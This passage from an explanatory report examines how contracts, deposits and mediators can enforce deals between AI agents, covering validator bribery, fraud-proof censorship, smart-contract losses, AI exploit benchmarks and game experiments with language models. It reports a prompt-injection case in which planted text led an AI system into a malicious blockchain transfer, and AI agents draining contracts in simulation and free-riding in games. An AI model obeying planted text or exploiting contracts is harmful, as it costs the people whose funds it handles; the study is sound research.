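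The third contract targets the lottery that chooses future block producers. The last validators to contribute to each draw can see how publishing or withholding their contribution would change the result. A validator that controls the last three contributions can choose among eight results or auction that choice. A briber who buys that choice can influence who is selected, even though the lottery is supposed to make it hard to know whom to bribe. Ethereum also makes validators' duties public at least 6.4 minutes ahead, which gives a briber time to make offers.

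Soóki-Tóth and colleagues expect self-interested operators to run software that scans for bribery contracts and automatically accepts any offer above a set amount.

### Keeping a fraud proof off the blockchain

A bribe can also stop evidence from reaching the contract. When an operator posts a false claim about a rollup's balances, a challenger has to get a series of moves onto the main blockchain before a deadline. The operator can pay the producer of each block to leave the challenger's move out. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) works out who wins the resulting bidding war.

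Suppose the challenger needs N moves in the next T blocks. For each block it offers a fee, and the attacker sees the offer and can match it to keep the move out. The challenger can divide its budget into N equal offers. The attacker can let N − 1 of them through, but has to match the offer in each of the remaining T − N + 1 blocks. It can therefore be sure of winning only if

attacker's budget ≥ challenger's budget × (T − N + 1)/N

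If the challenger has 20 dollars and needs 2 moves in 10 blocks, it offers 10 dollars in each block. The attacker must match that offer in nine of them, which costs 90 dollars.

On Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, the deadline is a week, or about 50,000 blocks, and a challenger needs at most about 60 moves. The attacker must therefore spend more than 800 times as much as the challenger. An attacker would gain about $10 billion by stealing everything on Arbitrum, so a challenger needs about $12 million to be safe.

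Some block producers make the defence cheaper. About 2% are thought to use Ethereum's default software, which includes the transactions that pay the most per unit of space. To keep a move out of one of their blocks, the attacker has to fill the rest of the block at the same price, which costs about 60 times the challenger's fee. This reduces the budget the challenger needs to $5.6 million. If about 20 producers could each add the move to a block, the challenger would need less than $1 million.

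Long deadlines help the challenger because the attacker must keep paying throughout. If Arbitrum shortened its deadline from a week to a day, the challenger's budget under the formula would rise from $12 million to about $85 million. Small, fast deals between AI agents could be worse protected. If the deadline were ten minutes (50 blocks), with 30 moves to make, an attacker could win with 70% of the challenger's budget.

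The sums also bring back the free-rider problem, because a challenger who keeps 12 million dollars ready protects everybody with money on the rollup. Berger and colleagues assume the defender has a budget but don't say where the money comes from.

### Enforcers that profit from an offence

Miners can have a reason to act against honest users even when neither party to a deal bribes them. Suppose a client paying a translator locks up 100 dollars, which the translator can claim by revealing a secret code before Friday and the client can take back after Friday. A dishonest client could bribe miners to ignore the translator's claim until after the deadline. Some contracts therefore make the client add a deposit, say 40 dollars, which miners may seize if the client asks for a refund after the translator has revealed the code.

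*Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack* (Awathare, 2025) shows how miners could abuse this power in one such design. The miners decide on their own to ignore the translator's claim. The client sees no claim on the blockchain and asks for its refund in good faith, which makes it look like a cheat. The miners seize the 40 dollars and share it, while the contract destroys the 100. Both honest parties lose, and the miners earn much more than the small fee they would have received for processing the claim.

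Awathare blames giving enforcement power to a third party outside the deal. In his alternative design, both parties post deposits, and miners can't seize them from a party that follows the rules. For the translator's claim, his design costs 17% more on Bitcoin than the one above. The attack also points to a risk in paying enforcers from confiscated deposits, since they may then gain by manufacturing offences.

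Yeo and Zhang (2025), in *Rational Censorship Attack*, describe how validators could collude to capture the whole reward system. A group with enough voting power to run the blockchain ignores messages from everybody else and keeps all the rewards. If the group holds two-thirds of the votes, a member with 10% of all votes gets 15% of the rewards instead of 10%. One public invitation is enough to organise this, because each validator would rather join than risk exclusion.

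The proof assumes that all validators are self-interested and that none is large enough to block the plan. It also assumes that the group knows how many validators it can exclude before outsiders notice and the currency loses its value. If the group can't judge that number, or its members care about the blockchain's reputation for other reasons, the plan is less attractive.

### Models and documented cases

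Most of this evidence comes from models and test contracts. Buterin noted in 2015 that his zero-cost bribe should also work on Bitcoin. Miners then earned 25 bitcoins per block, so an attacker could promise 25.01 to anyone who worked on its version of the ledger if that version lost. Nobody had brought Bitcoin down this way, and Buterin suggested that miners might be altruistic enough to make attackers doubt they would succeed. Ten years later, Sarenche and colleagues wrote that Bitcoin had still suffered no serious attack.

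But the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems. Karakostas and colleagues point out that bribes are hard to detect, especially if the briber pays outside the blockchain. A validator that votes for the wrong block may have taken money or may just have a slow connection.

Votes weighted by tokens have led to more visible disputes. Polymarket, a prediction market, lets holders of a token called UMA settle disputed bets, and holders with more tokens have more votes. In March 2025 they decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two governments hadn't signed one. Traders who lost money accused a large token holder of swinging the vote. Another dispute followed in July, when UMA holders decided that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had not worn a suit, despite press reports that he had.

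Neither dispute proves bribery, because the wording of a bet can be unclear and voters can disagree honestly about what counts as an agreement or a suit. But a token holder that has also placed a bet has a reason to vote for its own side even without a bribe. Suppose it stands to gain $1 million if its side wins and would be fined $5,000 for voting with the minority. Voting for its own bet is then worthwhile if doing so raises the chance of winning by more than half a percentage point.

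An outsider could take over the panel by buying the tokens that carry votes. If honest voters hold 20 million dollars' worth, the outsider needs slightly more than that to outvote them. It can sell the tokens afterwards, so its cost is the fall in their price. If they lose half their value, the takeover costs about 10 million dollars and pays off if the outsider can gain more than that from the rulings. A panel that is safe for one 100-dollar translation may not be safe if the same tokens decide 200,000 such deals at once, worth 20 million dollars in total.

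### Raising the price of corruption

The simplest defence is to pay enforcers more for honest work, so that they have more to lose. This does little to prevent the attack on Ethereum's votes. If the network paid ten times as much for each vote, the bribes would still total less than 0.9 ether, or about 3,300 dollars, but the amount of new ether created to pay validators would rise almost tenfold.

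Penalties work better when the blockchain can prove the offence. Karakostas and colleagues show that if validators lose their deposits for signing conflicting versions of the ledger, it is an equilibrium for all of them to be honest as long as no validator's bribe exceeds its deposit. They get the same result if the blockchain instead withholds newly created currency from offenders. Validators then don't have to lock up money, but the new currency makes ordinary users' holdings worth less.

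They also estimate how large a bribery budget the deposits can withstand. An attacker needs validators with at least a third of the stake to sign both versions, so the estimated limit is a third of all deposits. In January 2024 this was $21.5 billion for Ethereum and $30 million for Polkadot, a smaller blockchain. With a smaller budget, a briber may corrupt some validators, but there is an equilibrium in which too few accept bribes for the attack to succeed.

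The 21.5 billion dollars and the 334 dollars in Soóki-Tóth and colleagues' example are consistent, because the first figure concerns an offence that leaves proof and the second concerns votes that validators may legally cast. Deposits also don't protect against censorship, because nobody can prove that a block producer left out a transaction on purpose.

Even when an offence can be proved, deposits are a weaker deterrent if they are held in the blockchain's own currency, as they usually are, because a successful attack lowers that currency's value. Suppose a validator has a deposit worth 100,000 dollars and is offered a bribe of 20,000. If it expects the other validators to stay honest, it should refuse. But if it expects the attack to succeed and the currency to lose 90% of its value, refusing would save only 10,000 dollars, so it should accept. The more the attack lowers the currency's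 value, the smaller the bribes needed to sustain it. A deposit in dollars wouldn't have this problem.

Changes to Ethereum's rules could block specific attacks. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggest making each block final almost immediately, which would leave a briber no time to replace it. They also suggest longer waiting periods for validators that want to withdraw their deposits, and a lottery whose result nobody can influence. A shorter deadline for fraud proofs, unlike faster finality on the main blockchain, would help the attacker.

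### Paying informers

Another approach is to make corrupt enforcers distrust each other by rewarding the first one that reports the rest. *Breaking the Secret*, a 2026 paper on collusion among robots and other AI agents that act in the physical world, proposes a contract for this. The informer reports from an anonymous address, puts down a deposit and submits encrypted evidence. The system's manager places the reward in the contract, which pays it automatically once the collusion is confirmed.

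Anonymity is meant to protect the informer from retaliation, but the colluders can use contracts too. A blog post from Newcastle University describes how two cloud companies might agree to send a client the same wrong answer. Each puts a large deposit into a contract between them. A company that breaks the agreement loses its deposit to the other, and the company that started the scheme also pays the other a bribe to take part.

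Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Breaking Omertà* that if colluders can write any such contract, no system of rewards for informers can provide complete protection, because colluders can always threaten each other with a larger loss. Hiding the informer's identity doesn't prevent this, because when the informer can't be identified, the colluders' contract can destroy everybody's deposits, including the informer's. Colluders also have the advantage of moving last, since they can read the rules on informing before they design their own.

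However, the best scheme for informers can withstand threats much larger than the deposits behind it. If t members have to collude and each has deposited D in the honest system, the scheme withstands threats of up to about (t − 1)D per member. With 11 colluders and deposits of 100 dollars, each colluder would have to risk about 1,000 dollars in the secret contract to keep the others quiet. Kelkar and colleagues prove that no scheme can do much better with the same deposits.

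Collusion can also become unprofitable when enforcers provide a continuing service. The enforcers' honest deposits can stay locked up as a normal business cost. But a client that secretly buys a forbidden service from them would have to leave its own deposit in the colluders' contract indefinitely, because it could otherwise withdraw the money and inform on them later. Kelkar and colleagues argue that this permanent cost would probably cancel out the client's gain.

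All of this requires evidence that the contract can check. Kelkar and colleagues give examples of cryptographic systems in which colluding necessarily gives someone such evidence. A reviewer that accepts a bad translation in return for future work may leave no such evidence.

### Enforcers that refuse bribes

Many of the attacks fail if enough enforcers stay honest however large the bribe. On Ethereum, a briber with 10% of the stake can't replace a block if more than about 52% of the other validators refuse to take part. In the dispute over a fraud proof, the 2% of producers that follow the default software cut the challenger's costs by more than half, and they don't need to know that an attack is under way. Software that enforces rules by default, and that operators seldom change, may therefore provide much of the protection that the models leave out.

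But enforcers that refuse bribes can be outcompeted in the same way as peer punishers. Suppose six of the 11 reviewers reject the bad translation on principle. The bribe fails, but the translator still has to pay the other five. The six who refused earn 10 dollars each, while the five who took the bribe earn 11. A firm that replaces its less profitable review agents would therefore replace the honest ones.

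## How often enforcement code fails or is exploited

Unlike a reviewer checking a translator's work, a smart contract can't be bribed with a share of the proceeds. But its code may do something its authors didn't intend, or somebody may steal the keys that control the money. It may also work as designed and still punish an agent that did nothing wrong.

SlowMist, a blockchain security firm, recorded examples of the first two failures in October 2026. A lending contract counted a scheduled repayment as received when the date changed, so a borrower drew the same $1.01 million twice. On a prediction market, thieves used the owners' stolen keys to take about $398,000 from 29 wallets, and no contract malfunctioned.

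### Losses by cause

Contract bugs caused about 8% of the $3.1 billion lost across the industry in the first half of 2025, according to a circulating figure from a half-year report by Hacken (2025), another security firm. The report has three different totals for these losses: $263 million in the text, $273 million in the breakdown by cause, and $291 million when the quarterly figures are added up. The share is therefore between 8.5% and 9.4%, far below the 59% that Hacken attributes to access control failures, such as stolen keys and hijacked approvals.

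That share depends heavily on a single theft. Bybit, an exchange, lost $1.46 billion after attackers tampered with the interface its staff used to approve transfers. Without Bybit, contract bugs would account for about 17% of the total.

BeInCrypto's *Hacken's Q1 2026 Report Shows Where Web3 Security is Still Lacking* and Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) give more recent figures. A dash in the table means they don't give a separate figure.

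| | Total lost | Contract bugs | Access control and operations | Phishing and similar fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $3.09 billion | $273 million (9%) | $1.83 billion (59%) | $594 million (19%) |
| First quarter of 2026 | $483 million | $86 million (18%) | – | $306 million (63%) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $764 million | $88 million (11%) | $675 million (88%) | – |

Contract bugs are more common, however, and caused 44 of the 67 incidents in the second quarter of 2026. They cost $2 million on average, compared with $32 million for the 21 failures of access control and operations.

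The categories also overlap. Hacken counts a theft of $7.5 million from the exchange KiloEx as an access-control failure, although the cause was a permission check missing from a contract. CertiK's *Security Dashboard* (2026), by contrast, can overstate losses from code failures. It attributes 97% of October's losses to "exploits", which apparently include the theft of $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest exchange. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers got in through employees' devices and the company's internal tools. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) adds that they never stole Binance's keys, because its own systems signed the transactions they wrote.

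Calculating a failure rate from these figures also requires knowing how much money contracts hold. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) puts the total at more than $100 billion. Hacken's figures for the first half of 2026 imply losses to contract bugs of about $350 million a year, or at most 0.35% of the money held. At that rate, the expected loss on a $100 translation deal that lasts a week is less than a cent.

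But this average doesn't show the rare, very large losses. InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a software error cost Liquid Network, a system for moving bitcoin, about $320 million. The attackers returned $285 million after negotiations. If they had kept it all, that one error would have nearly doubled the yearly figure. A new escrow contract that few people have examined is probably riskier than the average.

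### Fixed code and changeable code

Developers can deploy a contract that nobody can alter. Agents that deposit money in it know that the rules won't change, but nobody can fix its bugs either. If someone discovers a flaw, the developers can only urge agents to withdraw their money, and some contracts don't allow early withdrawal.

Old contracts also remain open to attack after their developers have moved on. According to Hacken, three such contracts lost about $7.4 million in total in the second quarter of 2026. Raydium, an exchange, had disabled deposits to its old contracts on its website, but anyone could still deposit by sending transactions directly. At Thetanuts, an investment service, the flaw was in code that nobody had reviewed since its original audit.

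The usual alternative is to split the contract in two. One part holds the money and looks up its rules in the other, and an administrator can redirect it to a new set of rules. The administrator can then fix bugs, but anyone who controls the administrator's key can replace every rule at once. Attackers who took over the administrator's account at UPCX, a payments project, installed their own version of the contract and withdrew tokens worth about $70 million. Someone who obtained the key to a contract holding a translator's 40-dollar deposit could take the deposit the same way, even if the original code was well written.

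Developers can reduce this risk by requiring several people to sign a change and by delaying it so that users can leave before it takes effect. Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, required several signatures but had no delay. North Korean operators spent about six months deceiving Drift's team until they obtained signed approvals, then took $285 million in about twelve minutes. At zkSync, a rollup, an account that was supposed to need several signatures needed only one, so one stolen key cost zkSync about $5 million.

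A delay also holds up repairs. An attacker took $223 million from the exchange Cetus in 15 minutes, so a fix delayed by two days would have been useless. Some contracts therefore give a separate key the power to pause them but not to move money. Hacken, which sells an automatic pause product, estimates that such a pause could have saved up to 90% of the money at Cetus. But the key's holder could be tempted to misuse it by freezing the hotel contract on Thursday and releasing it after the Friday deadline. The translator would then lose its deposit for being late unless the contract extended the deadline. Ethereum's users once reversed a large theft from a fund called the DAO by changing the ledger itself, but they are unlikely to do that for a 40-dollar deposit.

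Attackers may not have to steal a key held by an AI agent if they can mislead the agent into using it. Hacken reports the first known case of a malicious blockchain transfer caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that misleads an AI system. The loss was about $174,000.

### What AI systems can find

AI systems have become good at attacking smart contracts. In December 2025 Anthropic described SCONE-bench, a test that scores AI agents by how much money they can take from contracts on a simulated blockchain. It contains 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025, according to Schneier on Security's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*. Some of the attacks happened after the tested models' training data ended, so they couldn't have read about them. According to CyberInsider, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together reproduced 19 attacks,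 worth $4.6 million, out of the 34 that took place after March 2025.

The researchers also had agents examine 2,849 recent contracts. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* reports that the agents found two previously unknown flaws. GPT-5's attacks earned $3,694 in simulation. Finding them cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract examined.

At those prices, an attacker spends about $1,740 for each flaw it finds. That wouldn't be worthwhile if every translation job had a separately written contract holding $100. But a market would probably use the same code for all its jobs, so one flaw could expose 200,000 deposits of $40 each, or $8 million.

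Results have improved quickly since then. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts whose exploits became public after January 1, 2026. With eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation. The next-best model took about $20 million. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the sum a leading model can take has recently doubled every 0.7 months. However, this sum is a rough measure of skill, because success on just one or two valuable contracts can make it jump.

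### Whether defenders gain as much

EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, tests how well AI agents can find flaws in contracts, repair them, and use them to drain funds. It contains 117 serious flaws from 40 audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at draining funds, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was released about six months earlier.

Agents did worse at defence than at attack. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that in the first version of the benchmark, which had 120 flaws, the best model exploited 72% and repaired 41.5%, and the best result for finding flaws was 45.6%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the repair and attack tests used fewer of the flaws, as TechInformed notes. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found at least four supposedly serious flaws in the data that nobody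 could exploit in practice.

Even with equal skill, defenders would have the harder task, because they have to find every flaw while an attacker needs only one. If a contract has three flaws and the rates above apply to each independently, an attacker would exploit at least one 98% of the time, while a defender would find all three 9% of the time. OpenAI observed that agents looking for flaws sometimes stop after the first one, so running them repeatedly should help.

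Defenders can use AI to check a contract for flaws before it holds any money. Each run costs a dollar or two, and they can delay deployment until the runs stop finding flaws. They lose this advantage once the contract is in use and nobody can change it. Such a contract has to withstand every model released while it holds money, so AI probably helps defenders of new code more than defenders of old code. AI can still help defenders find old flaws. Hacken reports that a language model helped identify a four-year-old bug in the cryptocurrency Zcash.

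It isn't yet clear whether AI tools have affected actual thefts. Hacken found no exploit in the second quarter of 2026 that investigators could tie to AI tools, and losses to contract bugs were 67% lower than a year earlier. But for the third quarter, it counted $1.18 billion stolen in 107 incidents and listed smart contracts among the main causes. Investigators usually see only an attacker's transactions, so they may not be able to tell whether AI helped write them.

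### Proving that the code is correct

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. For the hotel contract, the specification might require that the contract never pays out more than it received, that only the evaluator can approve the work, and that the translator loses its deposit only if it submits nothing by Friday. An escrow contract has only a few stages, so its properties should be much easier to prove than those of an exchange.

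This method can catch errors that reviewers miss. Before Ethereum began accepting validators' deposits in 2020, the firm Runtime Verification used it to check the contract that receives them and found several critical problems. Some came from bugs in the compiler, the program that translates a developer's code into instructions for the blockchain, so a reviewer who read only the developer's code could not have seen them.

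A proof could probably have prevented the theft from Cetus as well. The contract had a faulty check for overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space reserved for it. An attempt to prove that the check rejected every such number would have failed and exposed the bug.

But a proof covers only what people thought to specify. For the lending contract from October, a proof that lending never exceeded the limit according to the contract's own records would have succeeded, because those records were wrong. To rule out this error, the specification also had to state that a repayment counts only when the money arrives.

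Many of the largest losses have causes outside the code. KelpDAO, an investment service, lost $292 million in April 2026. It relied on software that released tokens on one blockchain when a single outside verifier confirmed a matching transfer on another, and attackers fed the verifier false data. Even a valid proof that tokens moved only with the verifier's approval would not have prevented the theft. Formal verification therefore helps mainly against bugs, which caused 11% of losses in that quarter, and does little against stolen keys and false reports.

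Such proofs also assume that the underlying cryptography is secure. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) reports that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and described no immediate threat to the public, so the statement gives no reason to conclude that any particular blockchain is affected. But a contract whose code permanently specifies one signature method can't switch to another if it needs to.

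### Penalties for the innocent

Ethereum has the longest large-scale record of automatic penalties. It slashed fewer than 500 validators between late 2020 and September 2025, when more than 1.2 million were active. That is fewer than one validator in 10,000 a year.

The best-known slashing cases were accidents. In February 2021, the staking firm Staked had 75 validators slashed after a technical fault made them sign conflicting messages. In September 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators that used SSV, a service that divides a validator's work among several operators. SSV's developers blamed operator mistakes, one during routine maintenance and another linked to a move from a different provider. Typically, an operator starts a second machine with the same key while the first is still running, and the two sign different votes. Those conflicting votes are enough for slashing under the rule,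 but they can't show whether the operator was careless or attacking the network.

Ethereum partly compensates for this by increasing the penalty when more validators offend at around the same time. Besides a small fixed penalty, each loses a share of its deposit equal to three times the slashed validators' share of all deposits. If the 39 validators had 32 ether each, this additional penalty came to about 0.003 ether apiece. If validators with a third of all deposits had offended together, they would have lost their entire deposits. The rule punishes coordinated attacks far more heavily than isolated mistakes, but it can also heavily punish accidents when many operators use the same faulty software.

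The hotel contract has no comparable way to judge intent, so if the translator's server fails an hour before the deadline, the translator loses the same 40 dollars as it would for cheating.

Mistakes also become more expensive when detection is poor. In the five-agent game, a contract that catches one free rider in a hundred needs a deposit of more than 400 coins to deter free riding. If it also mistakenly confiscates the deposit of one honest agent in a thousand, the deposit has to exceed 444 coins, and each honest agent loses an average of 0.44 coins a round. If the contract punished honest agents as often as free riders, no deposit would deter free riding.

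Bugs can have the same effect without a thief. Inverted logic or faulty calculation, which can send money in the wrong direction, was the most common type of flaw that Hacken's auditors found in the first half of 2026, making up 22% of the total. In a contract that imposes fines, a reversed condition could take the honest agent's deposit and return the cheat's. Another 16% of flaws could leave money permanently stuck.

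## What happens when language-model agents are given these mechanisms

Most of the laboratory evidence on punishment comes from people, who often resent cheats enough to pay to punish them. Language models may punish less, or punish the wrong agents, in which case programmable enforcement would be solving a different problem. Several experiments have now had groups of models play the same kinds of games, with and without enforcement.

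### Whether models punish cheats

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment first run with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could punish or reward each other or a group without sanctions. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Every agent received another 20 tokens for the last stage of the round, when members of the group with sanctions could spend a token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully and nobody punished, and 40 if everyone contributed nothing.

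The table counts an agent as a free rider in any round where it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The last column is an estimate from the paper's averages. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a token spent on punishment destroys four in total. The gap between what the contributions should have earned and what the agents earned therefore shows roughly how many tokens punishment destroyed.

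| Model | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders | Punishments for each reward | Tokens lost to punishment, per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | less than 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 8 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 3 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 2 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 2 |
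| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 11 |

The first four models don't reason at length before answering, and none of them free-rode. The other five are settings of reasoning models, and three of these free-rode in 30% to 69% of cases. In the original experiment, people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, but every model rewarded more often than it punished.

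GPT-4o earned more than any other model and almost never punished. Its agents were second-order free riders by the usual definition, because they contributed but punished nobody. This did no harm, since there were no cheats to punish. The experiment can't show whether rewards would deter a determined cheat, because each group consisted of copies of the same model. Most o1-mini agents, by contrast, stayed out of the group where others could punish them and contributed little or nothing. The models date from early 2025 or before, and o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini had only one run each.

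A second experiment found that punishment didn't raise contributions. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a ten-round, four-player public goods game with six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. In the human version, the option to punish raised final-round contributions from 3 tokens out of 20 to about 15. Among the models, it lowered them slightly at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

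Part of the difference is that human contributions decline over the rounds when nobody can punish, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Most groups still contributed between 8 and 16 tokens in the last round, so they had less need of punishment. The punishment also often hit the wrong agents. In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. This can't have been revenge, because being punished in one round had almost no connection with punishing others in the next. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. Teo concludes that these models keep to one way of playing instead of revising it as the game goes on, and such agents may not respond much to punishment.

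These are small, old models, and the software that read their answers recorded any punishment it couldn't parse as zero. Other models seem willing to pay to punish. *Outraged AI* (2025) gave models the role of an observer that sees one player treat another unfairly, loses nothing by it, and can pay to punish the offender. Over 60 trials with varying prices, it found that models put emotion ahead of cost. Models therefore differ in their willingness to punish, and a market with many different models won't necessarily have enough punishers.

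### Four dilemmas with contracts and mediators

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison of mechanisms. They told six models to maximise their own points and had them play each other in every combination, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a price and gains by naming one slightly lower than the other's.

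Two of the mechanisms, contracts and mediators, use a program for enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good rule for a mediator is to cooperate for both players if both delegate their moves to it, and to defect for a player that delegates alone. If both delegate, each earns 2. If one delegates and the other defects, the defector earns only 1, because the mediator defects too. Whatever the other player does, delegating earns at least as much as defecting, and nobody has to pay a fine or deposit.

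The agents designed these mechanisms themselves. Each proposed a contract or a mediator, then voted for any proposals it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes applied to the game. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, from 0% if everyone defected to 100% if everyone cooperated.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After simulated selection |
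|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, with the partner's recent record | 32% | – |
| Changing partners, with the records of the partner's past partners too | 23% | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated with any regularity. The newer models nearly always defected, including those that answered without extended reasoning, so the divide Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found between reasoning models and others had disappeared. The two experiments also used different instructions, since the earlier one didn't give its agents a goal.

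Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can in principle support cooperation. If every player would prefer some outcome to a given equilibrium of the original game, such as mutual defection, then a contract or a mediator lets them reach the payoffs of that outcome in an equilibrium that doesn't depend on empty threats. The same holds for repeated play, and for changing partners with the fuller records, if another round is likely enough. In the proof, the players follow the better plan as long as everyone else does and return to the original equilibrium once anyone deviates.

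However, the theorem still allows a bad equilibrium in which everyone defects and rejects every contract, because an agent gains nothing by being the only one to accept. The theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues is stronger, since under its rules for proposing and accepting contracts every equilibrium is efficient. Without that guarantee, only experiments can show which equilibrium the models will reach.

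The models reached cooperation much more easily with contracts and mediators than with reputation. In theory, fuller reputation records should help with second-order free riding because they show whom an agent refused to cooperate with. Without that information, an agent that refuses to cooperate with a cheat looks like a cheat itself. But the models cooperated less when they had the fuller records. They even cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no record. This is a good argument for enforcement by a program in deals between strangers, where no two agents meet often.

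Contracts and mediators mostly worked because a group needs only one good proposal. In most settings, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and agents nearly always accepted the winning contract. Mediators did slightly worse because two of the weaker models often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move but then picked a move at random to stay unpredictable.

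The gains were uneven. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what it would have gained from full cooperation. A figure above 100% is possible because contracts move payoffs between players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice.

In the simulated selection, models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps. This drove out the cooperative models when there was no mechanism, but when there was one, it drove out those that defected or used the mechanism badly, so cooperation became nearly universal. Peer punishers, by contrast, become rarer because they earn less. But the simulation only changed the shares of six existing models, so it couldn't produce a new agent that had learned to exploit the contracts, as selection in a real market might.

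### A market with cheats in it

A market simulation by Ng and Shen gave a very different ranking. Each of its 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, produced one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two. Agents could talk freely and bartered with seven to nine neighbours. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Each agent could see how its past partners had behaved.

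Ng and Shen added four cheats to the simulation after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. The cheats followed fixed code and never delivered. The table gives the average utility of an honest agent, summed over the rounds shown.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no added cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 added cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
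| Freedom to drop and replace neighbours | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Talk alone | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

When both agents delegated a trade to the mediator, it carried out both sides at once, so neither could cheat. Agents used it for 58% of trades. The regulator checked for signs such as cheating in more than 40% of recent trades, and gave offenders a warning, then rising fines, then a three-round suspension. The regulator made no difference in the first 50 rounds, but by the last 50 honest agents earned 13% more with it than with talk alone.

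Contracts did better than mediators in CoopEval but worse than plain talk here, partly because the agents here needed them less. Models in CoopEval achieved 7% of the possible gain without a mechanism, while these traders already did well by talking and remembering who had cheated them. Adding cheats changed this, and contracts did as well as talk in the last 50 rounds.

Contracts also took more work in the market than in CoopEval, where the agents agreed on a single contract for a single move. Each pair in the market had to propose, review, sign and carry out a separate contract for every deal, and either side could back out along the way. Of 4,817 proposed contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire without an answer. Of the 3,330 that came due, agents broke 21%.

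The penalty may also have been too small. An agent that broke a contract lost 6 utility, the value of two units of a good, whatever the size of the deal. Agents made far fewer trades than with talk alone, yet utility fell by only 7%, so the remaining trades must have been larger unless the count leaves some out. On a large order, an agent could gain more than 6 by keeping its goods and trading them elsewhere. In CoopEval, by contrast, a contract could set whatever payment was needed to make cheating unprofitable.

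The models' skill probably mattered too. GPT-4o, which is about as old as DeepSeek-V3, also did badly with contracts in CoopEval.

### Whether sanctions failed through free riding

Costly sanctions did worst. An agent could anonymously spend 1 utility to destroy 3 of another's. Ng and Shen conclude that agents left the punishing to others, and that this confirms the second-order free-rider problem. But they don't report how often agents used sanctions, and the totals suggest a different explanation.

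In the first 50 rounds, before any of the added cheats had arrived, honest agents earned 189 when they could both talk and punish, compared with 318 when they could only talk. Free riding on punishment can explain why adding sanctions didn't raise earnings, but not why earnings were so much lower. Even if no agent had punished anybody, the market should have done about as well as it did with talk alone, since the only difference would have been an option that nobody used.

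Too much punishment could explain the gap of 129. Each unit spent on a sanction destroys 4 in total, so an average of about 0.65 spent a round would account for all of it. Agents may instead have traded less because they feared anonymous sanctions, or the single run may have been unlucky. A count of the sanctions would settle much of the question.

The complaints system raises the same doubt. Ng and Shen write that filing fees discouraged agents from filing complaints and that cheats rarely faced a case. But agents can't lose a third of their utility to fees and fines from a court they seldom use.

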